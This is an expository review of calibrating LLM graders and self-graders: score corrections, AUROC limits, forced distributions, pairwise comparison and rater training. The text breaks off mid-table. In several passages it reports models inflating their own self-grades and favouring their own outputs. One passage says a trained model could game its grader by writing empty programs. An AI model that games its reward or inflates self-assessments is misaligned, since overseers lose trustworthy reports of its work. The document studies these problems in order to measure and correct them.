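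A cap on scores can restrict their range further. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of models graded diagnoses more strictly than medical experts did. The researchers corrected the panel's scores with isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never slopes down. This removed the average gap with the experts but squeezed the scores together, because it raised them all and none could go above 5.

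Percentile matching did much better in *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), which corrected four models' scores on five collections of text, all with a 1-to-5 scale. A version that updates after every new human grade ranked first of 17 methods and cut the average error from about 0.77 points to 0.53. The ranking partly rewards matching the distribution of human scores, which this method does by design, but the method's average error was also within 0.01 of the best. The paper's measure also penalizes large misses less than squared error does, and correcting scores on a five-point scale requires little learning.

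No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, one of the collections tested, where the rubric changes from item to item. A single correction can't work for several rubrics if the model is lenient under some and strict under others.

### How large a reference set, and how often to renew it

A simple offset needs few reference outputs. In the audit, the typical error was 167 points with 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. This matches what theory predicts:

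error with n reference essays = error with unlimited essays × √(1 + 1/n)

Applying a pass mark requires more than 10 outside-graded essays, even though the figures above are nearly as good with 10 as with 100. The offset is typically off by about 50 points with 10 essays and about 16 with 100. An error in the offset shifts every essay's score in the same direction, so with 10 essays a whole class could gain or lose about 50 points.

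More complicated corrections need more data. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) recommends 32 reference items for matching the mean and spread. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping after 200 human grades left the error 5–6% above its lowest point in a run, and stopping after 100 left it about 9% above. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) found that a linear correction was better than a flexible curve with 100 reference items but worse with 1,500.

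Each new version of a model needs its own correction. Correcting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately, with 100 reference essays each, removes the 133-point drop between them on average, but any one correction would still typically be off by 6.6 points.

Checking for a change takes less work than correcting it, because the old and new versions can score the same essays without any new human grades. With 20 essays, this check detected four of the audit's five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays to detect.

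### Why a correction leaves AUROC unchanged

These results concern models grading other people's work. For self-grading, the main limit is that a strictly increasing correction can't change the AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and such a correction preserves both the order and any ties.

The offset and linear corrections are strictly increasing. Isotonic regression and percentile matching can merge neighboring scores, which creates ties but never reverses the order of two scores.

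For pass/fail decisions, a strictly increasing correction is equivalent to moving the pass mark. It can fix a badly placed pass mark, but it can't help if the model scores its wrong answers as highly as its right ones.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, offer a clear example. They had coding agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then had a separate agent built on the same model read each patch and estimate the probability that it worked. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of its patches worked. To correct the estimates, the researchers used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to known results:

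corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × score + b)))

The fit chooses a and b. The researchers measured the result by calibration error, which is the average gap, among patches with similar estimates, between the stated probability and the share that worked. Platt scaling reduced it from 0.42 to 0.01, which is nearly perfect. But the AUROC before the correction was only 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.70, so the estimates may have been no better than chance at telling working patches from failing ones. Platt scaling couldn't improve the AUROC, because an increasing curve keeps the estimates in the same order.

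Calibration error can be this low even if the estimates don't differ from each other. An agent that gave every patch a 35% chance would have a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) reports this problem with token probabilities for code. After Platt scaling, nearly all the predictions were close to the average success rate, so the low calibration error was little evidence that they were useful.

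The 0.58 is also far below the 0.99 that GPT-5 achieved on its own patches in a fresh context, so a fresh context doesn't guarantee good self-grades. The tasks behind the 0.58 were harder, with patches averaging 107 lines across four files, and the reviewing agent could read the code but not run it.

Other attempts to correct self-grades follow the same pattern. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.2 3B's stated confidence from 0.568 to 0.008 on one set of factual questions. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that correcting code models' token confidence brought it closer to the true success rate but did little to help predict which programs would work.

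The most extreme case is in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), where a model based on Gemma 2 9B stated a confidence of 100 in practically every answer. A correction that uses only the score cannot distinguish between answers with the same score.

Changing the prompt can change the order of the scores, which these corrections can't do. Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. GPT's estimates fell by 0.12 for broken patches and 0.11 for working ones, which is nearly a constant offset. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 0.16 for broken patches and 0.08 for working ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. That gain could be due to chance because there were only 27 working patches.

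A correction can also change the order of the outputs if it uses more information than the score. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) used the text of both answers to correct a model's confidence in pairwise comparisons. This reduced calibration error by a median of about 46% for comparisons grouped by whether the answers came from the grader's own model family. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points across five datasets. The researchers didn't test numeric scores. Output length would be an obvious input to a correction for self-grading, since Pombal and colleagues found that models were most lenient toward their longest programs.

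### When the reference set comes from other authors

People may want to reuse a reference set they already have, but it usually contains other authors' work. Suppose the pass mark is 6 and a model adds 0.5 points to everything other authors write. On its own work, it adds 0.5 points to right answers but 2 points to wrong ones.

| Model's own answers | Trusted score | Self-grade | Corrected using others' work (−0.5) | Corrected using its own work (−1.25) |
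|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| Wrong | 5 | 7 | 6.5 | 5.75 |
| Right | 6 | 6.5 | 6 | 5.25 |
| Right | 8 | 8.5 | 8 | 7.25 |

Subtracting 0.5 corrects every score exactly on other authors' work, but on the model's own work it leaves both wrong answers 1.5 points too high, and one of them passes. Subtracting 1.25, the average excess on the model's own four answers, fails both wrong answers but also a right one. No pass mark can separate the right answers from the wrong ones, because one wrong answer has a self-grade of 7 and one right answer has 6.5. The AUROC is 0.75 in all three columns of self-grades. With a reference set of other authors' work, the AUROC could have been 1.0 and the problem could have gone unnoticed.

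Even an offset learned from the model's own work depends on how often the model is wrong:

average excess = 0.5 + 1.5 × share of answers that are wrong

The offset is 0.65 when 10% of the model's answers are wrong and 1.85 when 90% are wrong, so a correction learned on easy tasks will be too small for hard ones.

*K-Bench* (2026) tests models on scientists' requests and uses three models to grade the results. The strictest grader, gpt-5.6-sol, scored eight other models between 0.37 and 1.82 points lower than the other two graders did. It was less strict with itself, with an own-work term of +0.83. An offset learned from its grades of other models would raise its scores to the other graders' level on average, but leave its self-grades 0.83 points too high. Grok 4.5's own-work term was +0.11, so correcting its scores this way would do little harm.

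Yes-or-no grades have the same problem, and it can be worse. The standard way to estimate a model's true accuracy from them is the Rogan–Gladen correction, borrowed from medical testing:

estimated accuracy = (share passed − share of wrong answers passed) / (share of right answers passed − share of wrong answers passed)

Suppose a grader passes 80% of right answers, whoever wrote them, but passes 60% of its own wrong answers and 40% of other authors' wrong answers. If half of its own answers are right, it passes 70% of them. Correcting that figure with the rates learned from other authors gives an estimated accuracy of (0.7 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4), or 75%, which is further from the true 50% than the raw pass rate was. Dividing by 0.4 magnifies the error, and this divisor is smaller for graders that are worse at telling right from wrong.

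Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found with real data, although not in self-grading, that applying the same correction to two models can make the comparison between them less accurate. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After one correction shared by both models, Gemma was 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Mistral was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so one set of error rates couldn't fit both.

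Giving each model its own reference set removed the false certainty, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from about −64 to +53 points. A different estimator worked better:

estimated accuracy = trusted accuracy in the reference set + λ × (share of new answers passed − share of reference answers passed)

The weight λ shrinks when the grader is poor, so the estimate relies more on the human grades. The estimate correctly put Gemma ahead, but the 14.9-point lead was too large.

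The reference set should consist of the model's own outputs, and the model should grade them in the format it will use in practice. *Self-Attribution Bias* shows why the format matters, since GPT-5 graded its own patches less accurately in the response that produced them than in a fresh context. The outputs should also come from the stage where the score will be used. In a revision loop, that means final versions, because self-grades can become more inflated with each round.

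A small set of new human grades can show whether a correction still works. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes testing whether the average remaining error is zero for each new model or period, and refitting the correction if it isn't. An average of zero can hide errors that cancel out. In the example above, subtracting 1.25 gives an average error of zero, but the scores for wrong answers are still 0.75 points too high and those for right answers 0.75 too low. Checking high and low scores separately, which the paper also suggests, can catch such errors.

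### Training a model to predict an outside grade

Training can change the self-grader itself, so the limit on AUROC doesn't apply to training. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to answer open-ended requests and then predict how GPT-5.4 would score each answer from 0 to 9 on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness.

The training alternated between two phases. In the first, the model earned rewards for good answers and accurate predictions. In the second, the researchers replaced its predictions with GPT-5.4's actual scores and trained it on those scores alone, leaving the answers untouched. They repeated both phases for 15 rounds because the first phase changes the answers, and a self-grader trained on the old ones would soon be out of date.

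The researchers also tried to prevent range restriction. Most of GPT-5.4's scores were in the middle of the scale, so a model could do fairly well by always predicting a middling score. To discourage this, they selected training examples from across the range and penalized large errors more heavily. The trained model was about equally accurate across the scale, whereas the untrained model had been least accurate on extreme scores.

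Training on 160 different requests reduced the average prediction error by 0.25 to 0.66 points, depending on the test. A simpler method that used about 5,000 requests improved the predictions less. The gains also held when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite supplied the outside scores, so the model had not just learned the quirks of GPT-5.4's scoring. But no people graded the answers. If all three outside graders overrate the same kind of answer, the model will have learned to overrate it too.

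## Forced distributions and rankings

A forced distribution fixes in advance what share of items may receive each score, so a grader can't give everything an 8 or a 9. It also avoids the time and expense of correcting scores against outside grades.

Companies adopted forced distributions to stop managers from rating everyone highly, or everyone about the same. As Loberg, Nüesch and Foege (2021) describe in *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration*, General Electric made its managers rate 20% of employees as top performers, 70% as average and 10% as poor. Ford used 10%, 80% and 10%. Top performers get large bonuses, while poor performers get none and may lose their jobs, which is why the system is nicknamed "rank and yank".

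### What forcing does to people at work

Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith (2005) simulated companies that fire their lowest-rated employees every year and hire replacements. Newswise reports that the average potential of the workforce rose by about 16% a year for the first two years, 2% in year six and 1% in year ten, and not at all after year 20. The gains probably shrink because, once the weakest employees have gone, the next to be fired are hardly worse than their replacements. A later simulation, *A new hope for rank and yank* (2011), found that giving people a probation period before firing them keeps some of the gains, and that using the system only temporarily may do more harm than good. In both simulations, the gains come from replacing people rather than from rating them more accurately.

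A forced distribution can also make people work harder. *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (Berger et al.) reports a laboratory experiment in which supervisors rated workers whose bonuses depended on the ratings. Productivity was 6% to 12% higher when supervisors had to give differentiated grades. The effect was less clear when participants had already worked under free ratings, and the forced distribution did harm when workers could easily sabotage each other.

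Loberg and her co-authors found that forced distributions can do harm even without sabotage. In each of their groups, a supervisor divided a bonus among three workers after every round. Some supervisors could divide it as they liked, while others had to give two-thirds to one worker, one-third to another and nothing to the last.

| Task | Free bonuses | Forced bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting cards alone (seconds) | 314 | 274 |
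| Sorting cards as a team (seconds) | 395 | 472 |
| Answering questions with pooled information (average error) | 8.1% | 20.6% |

Forcing a distribution on bonuses made people work faster alone but slower together. In the last task, each worker held information that the others needed, and workers under the forced distribution wrote about a third fewer words to each other. They also considered the bonuses less fair in both group tasks, but the difference was not reliable when they worked alone.

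When supervisors in the team card task could divide the bonus pool freely, 58% of the bonuses were exactly one-third of the pool, an equal share. Loberg and colleagues interpret this as central tendency. That may be unfair to the supervisors, who could time only the team as a whole. An equal split is a reasonable rating when there is little evidence about who contributed most.

Raters dislike forced distributions too. *Tournament-Based Performance Evaluation and Systematic Misallocation* (McEntire, 2025) summarizes a 2009 study by Schleicher, Bull and Green, in which managers considered forced distributions harder and less fair than ordinary ratings, especially when they believed that everyone on their team performed well.

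Many of these objections, such as lower morale, sabotage and withheld information, concern how employees react to being ranked, so they don't apply when a model grades a batch of drafts. McEntire's expectation that meetings comparing ratings across teams will favor the most persuasive manager doesn't apply either, because no managers argue for the drafts. But the main benefit, greater effort, also disappears because the drafts are already written. Forcing could still be useful if it makes the scores more accurate, but the experiments on effort and cooperation don't show whether it does.

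### Why small teams cause errors

McEntire argues that the outcomes of forced ranking are indistinguishable from chance. The argument rests on a simulation of 994 engineers in 142 teams of seven. Each manager knows exactly how good everyone on the team is, fires the weakest and promotes the strongest. Even so, 32% of the people fired are not among the weakest 15% of the company.

This figure doesn't need a simulation. A manager fires the wrong person whenever the team contains nobody from the company's weakest 15%, and the chance of that is:

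0.85⁷ = 0.32

The share of wrong firings rises to 53% when some teams are much stronger than others, which happens if good managers attract good people. The weakest member of a strong team is then fired, while the best member of a weak team stays.

Forced ranking is still more accurate than firing people at random. A lottery would pick someone from the weakest 15% of employees 15% of the time, while forced ranking does so 68% of the time with random teams and about 46% with uneven ones. Larger teams reduce the share of wrong firings, to 23% for teams of nine, because the company fires fewer people, but it also misses more of the weakest employees, 64 instead of 52.

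### A quota on a batch of answers

A program can impose the same kind of rule on a model by passing a fixed number of answers from each batch. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are good and the program passes the top seven of every ten. If the answers are independent, the chance that a batch contains exactly seven good ones is:

120 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ = 0.27

Suppose a program passes the seven top-ranked answers in every batch of ten, and each answer independently has a 70% chance of being good. Exactly seven answers are good in about 27% of batches. In another 38%, more than seven are good, so the program fails at least one good answer. In the remaining 35%, fewer than seven are good, so it passes at least one bad answer. Even if the grader ranks every answer perfectly, the program makes an average of 1.1 mistakes per batch.

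Bigger batches reduce mistakes because the share of good answers varies less from one batch to the next. Passing the top 70 of every 100 answers causes about 3.7 mistakes per 100, compared with 11 per 100 when passing the top 7 of every 10.

The calculation is too optimistic if each batch contains ten answers to the same question, because such answers tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, the model always gets 70% of the questions right and always gets the others wrong. Every batch is then all good, so that the quota fails three good answers, or all bad, so that it passes seven bad ones:

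average mistakes per batch = 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2

Passing seven answers at random would also cause 4.2 mistakes on average, so the quota is worthless here despite a perfect ranking.

Ranking is most dangerous when all ten answers in a batch are bad. The ranks don't show whether the top answer is excellent or only the least bad, so a program that relies on them could submit a bad answer or train on it.

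For the same reason, forced scores from different batches aren't comparable. In this example, a rule requires one 4, one 6, one 8 and one 10 in every batch of four drafts.

| | Weakest | Third | Second | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted scores, batch 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Trusted scores, batch 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Forced scores, either batch | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

A draft worth 6 gets a 10 in batch 1 and a 4 in batch 2. The grader ordered both batches correctly, but merging their scores puts a draft worth 5 above one worth 7. Adding the same few outputs with trusted scores to every batch would reveal the difference in quality between batches, though it requires some outside grades. For example, a reference output worth 6 would tie for first in batch 1 and for last in batch 2.

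No known published study tests score quotas on model graders, whether they grade their own outputs or others' work. The closest method is a prompt in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) that has a model score several responses together and forbids it to give any two the same score. The model can still score everything between 7 and 10. BatchEval, a method that *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) describes, is less restrictive. The model scores responses ten at a time over five rounds, and each new batch mixes responses with different earlier scores so that the model sees a range of quality.

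### Scoring answers side by side

There also seems to be no direct test of ranking answers first and scoring them afterward. Scoring several answers in one prompt is similar, because the model has to compare them before it settles on numbers. There is good evidence on this for self-grading. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had two models write 128 answers to each problem and then score their own answers one at a time, in pairs or in random groups of four. Each answer's final score was its average over several rounds with new groups.

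On one mathematics problem, comparing answers helped gpt-oss-20b detect an error that it usually missed when it graded an answer alone. The task was to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers, which is 1/576. Some solutions wrongly assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1 and arrived at 576. When the model scored one of these solutions alone, it gave a 10 in 19 of 20 attempts, for an average of 9.95. When it scored the same solution in groups of four, it gave a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 attempts, for an average of 2.60. In one of these groups, the model identified that the final answers differed, checked the assumption, and gave the one correct solution a 10 and the three wrong ones a 1.

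The benefit depends on the answers in a group disagreeing. Only 45 of the 128 answers to this problem were right, so about a quarter of the random groups containing the wrong answer would have had no right answer in them. Such groups may explain the other three scores, which must have been much higher, because the model would have no conflict to investigate if all four answers made the same mistake.

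Across the mathematics and puzzle problems, groups of four improved the accuracy of the chosen answer by 2 to 7 percentage points over the better of the other two methods. On programming problems, all three methods were about equally accurate.

Repeating the grading helps only up to a point. Buvanesh and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer scores at least as high as a right one. If this happens with probability p for a particular pair, then:

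p = p² + p(1 − p)

If p is the probability that the model ranks the wrong answer first, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). When p is 0.5, both are 0.25, and the order often changes from one grading to the next. When p is 0.9, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is 0.09, and the model puts the wrong answer first almost every time. Averaging more gradings makes the order more stable, but it also makes an error more likely for any pair in which the wrong answer has the higher average score.

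In the experiments, the variance kept falling while the bias leveled off. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that with many more rounds, bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining error. On average, the accuracy of the chosen answers plateaued 14.3 points below the share of problems with at least one right answer among the 128.

A stronger outside grader reduced the bias. When gpt-oss-20b replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the grader of Qwen's answers, the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 17% to 7% in mathematics and from 23% to 13% in programming. The accuracy of the chosen answer rose from 67.6% to 75.0% in mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% in programming.

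These error rates don't measure bias in batches where every answer is bad, because Buvanesh and colleagues set the error to zero when a problem has no right answers. Group size also involves a trade-off, since groups of eight increased the bias on programming problems but a quota works better with large batches. A program could avoid this trade-off by scoring answers in small random groups and applying the quota to the whole pool.

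### Choosing the better of two

Pairwise comparison is the smallest possible forced ranking. Singh and colleagues compared it with absolute self-grading by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight patches for each of 300 software bugs. Submitting the first patch fixed 26.3% of the bugs, submitting the one with the highest absolute self-grade fixed 28.3%, and submitting the one chosen by pairwise comparison fixed 33.3%. The model saw only the bug report and the patches, so it couldn't run tests.

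Part of the advantage of pairwise comparison comes from breaking ties. On one programming problem, a small Qwen model gave 12 of its 16 solutions a perfect 10, although only four were right, and the system submitted one that was too slow. Pairwise comparison selected a faster solution that worked. On another problem, only one of the 16 solutions was right. When scored individually, it got an 8 while a wrong solution got a 10, but it won its pairwise comparisons.

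Model graders generally do well when one answer is right and the other is wrong. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), a majority vote of graders picked the right answer 87.9% of the time.

Graders comparing two answers do much worse when neither is better. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) gave graders pairs of responses that matched in quality. The graders tended not to declare ties, even though the prompt allowed it, and they favored responses that were assertive, long-winded or flattering. When they scored the responses separately, they often correctly gave both the same score. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini's separate scores for two responses differed by an average of only 0.36 points out of 10. The model still picked winners when comparing them, and for many questions with almost no difference in scores, the winner changed when it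 repeated the comparison.

Two answers with the same score may differ in quality or be equally good. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 usually found the better of two answers it had scored equally, but the experiment included only ties between answers that differed in quality. When the answers are equally good, a program that needs only one can pick either without harm. The choice matters if someone takes the result as evidence that the winner is better, or if training rewards the assertive style that won.

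### Asking for the full scale

The simplest way to spread out scores is to tell the model to use the whole scale. In the closest test on self-grades, *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers to 2,284 questions on thirteen scales. On a scale of 0 to 5, it gave 78.9% of its answers a 5. On a scale of 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, apparently because it favored a round number over the maximum.

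The researchers then told the model to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer. On the odd scale, it gave the maximum to 65.7% of its programs, compared with 11.4% when the prompt only listed the permitted scores. For mathematics, the figures were 95.4% and 72.4%.

A prompt can change which scores a model uses, but this instruction pushed scores toward the top, where GPT-5-mini's self-grades were already clustered on the ordinary scale. Kim and colleagues did not test a prompt that asks for more low scores, or check whether their instruction improved the ranking of the answers.

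There is some reason to doubt that telling a model to spread out its scores would change how it ranks answers. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, changing the grading prompt shifted the scores that two gpt-oss models gave to mathematics solutions, but the rankings from different prompts correlated above 0.9. The prompts differed in their scales and instructions, but none included a direct instruction to spread scores out.

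Training can put stronger pressure on a model to spread out its scores. Singh and colleagues trained a model to write programs and score pairs of them, with rewards for scores close to the truth. The model learned to give every program a middling score, which avoided large errors but wasn't useful. The researchers stopped this by rewarding only scores within 0.2 of the truth on a scale of 0 to 1, so the model had to give a working program at least 0.8 and a broken one at most 0.2. This rule forces the model to commit but, unlike a quota, doesn't fix how many programs may pass. It requires tests that show which programs work.

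The researchers also had to leave out pairs of two broken programs. With such pairs included, the model could learn to game its grader during training, earning rewards by writing empty programs, which are easy to recognize as wrong.

### What a forced spread leaves wrong

A forced distribution fixes the mean and standard deviation of the scores, whatever the grader does. If a rule requires one 3, one 5, one 6 and one 8 for the four drafts in the earlier example, even a grader that ranks the drafts in reverse order will match the trusted scores on both statistics. Neither statistic can then show leniency or range restriction.

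A forced distribution improves the order of the outputs only if it makes the grader examine them more closely. If a program applies the quota after the model has scored everything, it is matching percentiles to an assumed distribution instead of a measured one. This can't correct the order, and ties still need to be broken.

Forced distributions and rankings can also magnify the effect of self-preference when a batch mixes a model's own work with work by others. Suppose a grader adds 0.2 points to its own drafts, and a batch contains two of them and two by a rival, all worth a 6. All four pass if the pass mark is 6, but if only two can pass, the grader's own drafts take both places because of a bias too small to notice in the scores.

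Pombal and colleagues had open models judge how well answers followed simple instructions, and found significantly stronger self-preference when the models compared two answers than when they scored each one separately or went through a checklist. The researchers suggest that a model may recognize its own answer more easily when it sees another model's answer alongside it.

This is consistent with the gains that Singh's and Buvanesh's teams measured, because every answer in their batches came from the same model, so a uniform bonus for its own work cancels out. Comparing answers side by side is therefore a sensible way for a model to choose among its own attempts, but it is unreliable for deciding whether the best of them beats someone else's.

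## Rater training, described scales and rubrics

A forced distribution limits which scores a grader can give, but it doesn't teach the grader to tell good work from bad. Psychologists have tried to teach human raters this in two main ways. *Error training* explains leniency, halo and central tendency and warns raters to avoid them. *Frame-of-reference training* teaches a shared standard. Raters learn what good, average and poor performance look like, rate practice cases, and are then told the correct ratings and the reasons for them.

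In prompts for language models, an instruction to be strict is roughly equivalent to rater error training, and a set of scored examples is roughly equivalent to frame-of-reference training.

### What the two kinds of training do to people

Rater error training often lowers ratings and spreads them out, which helps only if they were too high or too similar to begin with. Raters can make these changes without examining the work more carefully. In 1980, Bernardin and Pence found that the training gave raters new response habits and made their ratings less accurate. This is less surprising given that Murphy and Balzer found, in *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, almost no correlation between the usual error statistics and accuracy.

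In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 students to error training, "accuracy training" (a form of frame-of-reference training), both, or neither. The students watched Borman's videotapes of managers talking with a problem subordinate, for which experts had supplied the true scores. Each course lasted 90 minutes and used the same two practice tapes. Students in error training discussed their ratings in terms of rating errors. Students in accuracy training discussed which behavior belongs at each level of the scale and learned how accurate their practice ratings were. Everyone then rated six other managers on five qualities, from 1 to 7.

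| Training | Average distance from true score | Correlation with true scores | Leniency | Halo error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | .68 | +0.27 | 0.50 |
| Error training | 1.22 | .77 | +0.38 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy training | 0.92 | .84 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| Both | 1.06 | .77 | −0.03 | 0.11 |

Halo error here is how far the correlations among a student's ratings exceeded the true correlations, after a standard transformation. Pulakos averaged the correlations between ratings and true scores on the same transformed scale, and the table shows these averages converted back to ordinary correlations.

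Error training removed nearly all the halo error but didn't reliably bring the ratings closer to the true scores. Accuracy training left most of the halo in place, but it removed the leniency and reduced the average distance from the true scores by almost a third. It also improved the order of the ratings, raising the correlation from .68 to .84. Error training raised the correlation too, to .77, so it did better here than in Bernardin and Pence's experiment.

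Adding error training to accuracy training lowered the correlation from .84 to .77. Several students said they had spread out their ratings to avoid errors, although they would have preferred to rate some managers more uniformly. But the combined course also covered twice as much material in the same 90 minutes, which may explain the result.

Later research supports frame-of-reference training. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, pooled the existing studies and found that the training improved accuracy by d = 0.83. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the typical trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, drew on more than four times as many studies and found a smaller gain of d = 0.50, which puts the typical trained rater ahead of about 69% of untrained raters.

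The gain from frame-of-reference training also depends on the measure of accuracy. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest improvements on Borman's measure, which correlates a rater's scores with the true scores separately for each quality. The training can improve that correlation, which a simple correction for leniency can't do.

### Scales that describe each level

Another approach is to put the standard on the rating form. A *behaviorally anchored rating scale* describes typical behavior at each level of the scale. These descriptions are the "anchors", a term unrelated here to anchoring on an earlier score. To build a scale, people who know the job collect examples of effective and ineffective behavior and group them into qualities such as handling conflict. A second group sorts the examples again without seeing the first group's choices, and the designers discard any example that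 the two groups assigned to different qualities. Experts then rate how effective the behavior in each remaining example is, and the designers keep the examples on which the experts agree. On one of the scales that Pulakos used, the anchor for a top score in developing a subordinate describes a manager who sets specific days and times to discuss progress.

This work has had mixed results. Pulakos reviewed studies comparing behaviorally anchored scales with other formats and found that the anchored scales had little or no advantage and sometimes did worse, though some researchers may have built them poorly. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* also concluded that changing the scale had not been particularly useful. In an experiment by Heneman, people rated traits more accurately than behaviors, perhaps because they naturally think about others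 in terms of traits.

In Pulakos's experiment, the same scales produced much better ratings after students had practiced with them, perhaps because giving people a form isn't enough to make them think in its categories. But the training improved accuracy on only three of the five qualities. Pulakos suggests that the descriptions of the other two were too vague. One mentioned discussing problems in a "warm and supportive manner", which is harder to recognize than a scheduled meeting. She proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

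### Telling a model to be strict

Telling a model to grade strictly mostly lowers the mean score it gives. Habibullah and colleagues used a preamble that told models to grade students' code harshly. It helped some models on an exam they had graded too generously but hurt most of them on another. This happens when a grader subtracts points without getting better at finding mistakes.

The closest evidence on self-grading is similar. Kaddour and colleagues' instruction to look for bugs lowered GPT's estimates about equally for working and broken patches, and Claude's apparent improvement could be due to chance. Zhou's grader still passed most wrong answers even when told to reject any answer it was uncertain about. Making it commit to its own answer first did help, and this changed how it did the grading.

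No known published study gives a model full error training, which defines leniency and halo and warns against each. Results from human raters suggest that such a study should measure the rank order of the scores as well as their mean and spread.

### Scored examples and rewritten codebooks

Scored examples can make a model's grading more accurate, but not equally for good and bad work. In the clock-drawing experiment, they helped GPT-5 much more with the best drawings than with the worst. Scored examples also show the grader only what score each item received, whereas frame-of-reference training explains why.

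Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried to recover the reasons behind human scores that came without explanations. They had a reasoning model grade each item 16 times and kept the first reasoning that reached the human's score. They then had a model turn these explanations into a new codebook, the written guide that graders follow. The model wrote step-by-step instructions based on ten explanations per score level. It also drew typical criticisms from another 50 per level and used them to rewrite the description of each score.

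For example, the original codebook described a story with a complexity score of 2 as somewhat simple, with few elaborate elements. The new codebook added that those elements are underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected. People had given one story a 2, while Claude gave it a 1 and DeepSeek a 3. With the new codebook, both models gave it a 2.

Four models then graded stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot responses with the old and new codebooks. The researchers measured the models' agreement with people using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average tau rose from .316 to .361. If ties are ignored, the models ordered about 68% of pairs as people did, up from about 66%. The average squared error fell from 2.03 to 1.65.

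Tau depends only on order, so the small gain in tau shows that the new codebooks improved the ranking and didn't just shift the mean. Zhang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the codebook separately on three tasks. Each cell below gives tau followed by the average squared error.

| Task | Original | New instructions only | New score descriptions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging a story is | .303 / 2.04 | .372 / 1.87 | .380 / 1.70 | .380 / 1.53 |
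| Correctness of a chatbot response | .354 / 1.92 | .374 / 1.83 | .359 / 1.84 | .370 / 1.72 |
| Consistency of a summary | .166 / 2.86 | .168 / 2.41 | .185 / 2.60 | .188 / 2.59 |

The new score descriptions are the closest equivalent to a behaviorally anchored scale. They improved the ranking of stories and, slightly, of summaries, but made almost no difference for chatbot responses. The new instructions reduced the squared error for summaries by 16% but barely changed their ranking. The instructions probably shifted the scores or changed their spread without helping the models tell good summaries from bad ones.

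Models can also agree more with people while agreeing less with each other. For story engagement, the new codebook lowered agreement among the four models from .88 to .81, where 1 is perfect. The models may have agreed more under the old codebook because they shared a bias.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on the recovered explanations. Its average tau rose from .197 to .281, while training on the scores alone left it at .191. The difference seems to support the assumption behind frame-of-reference training that raters learn more from reasons than from scores, but some of it may come from a loss of reasoning. The small model normally reasons before it answers, and training on scores alone taught it to skip that step.

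In all these tests, models graded work by other authors. The training in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* is the closest thing to frame-of-reference training for self-grading, and it did more than lower the mean of a model's self-grades. But the feedback came from another model, and frame-of-reference training can only be as good as the standard it teaches.

### Halo and scoring one quality at a time

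Rubrics often ask for separate scores on several qualities, which makes halo possible, where a grader's overall impression influences all the scores. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so correlated scores alone don't show halo. Sunkavalli therefore measured it as the average correlation between residuals, the differences between the grader's scores and the Rasch model's predictions. If a grader scores an essay above the prediction on organization and also on grammar, vocabulary and everything else, halo may be the cause.

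Halo averaged .26 for the models on the Portuguese essays and .15 for trained raters on two sets of English essays. Because this gap could reflect differences in the essays, rubrics and languages, Sunkavalli had the models score the English essays on the same qualities as the trained raters, and analyzed all the scores together.

| Essay set | Models, median | Models, range | Trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
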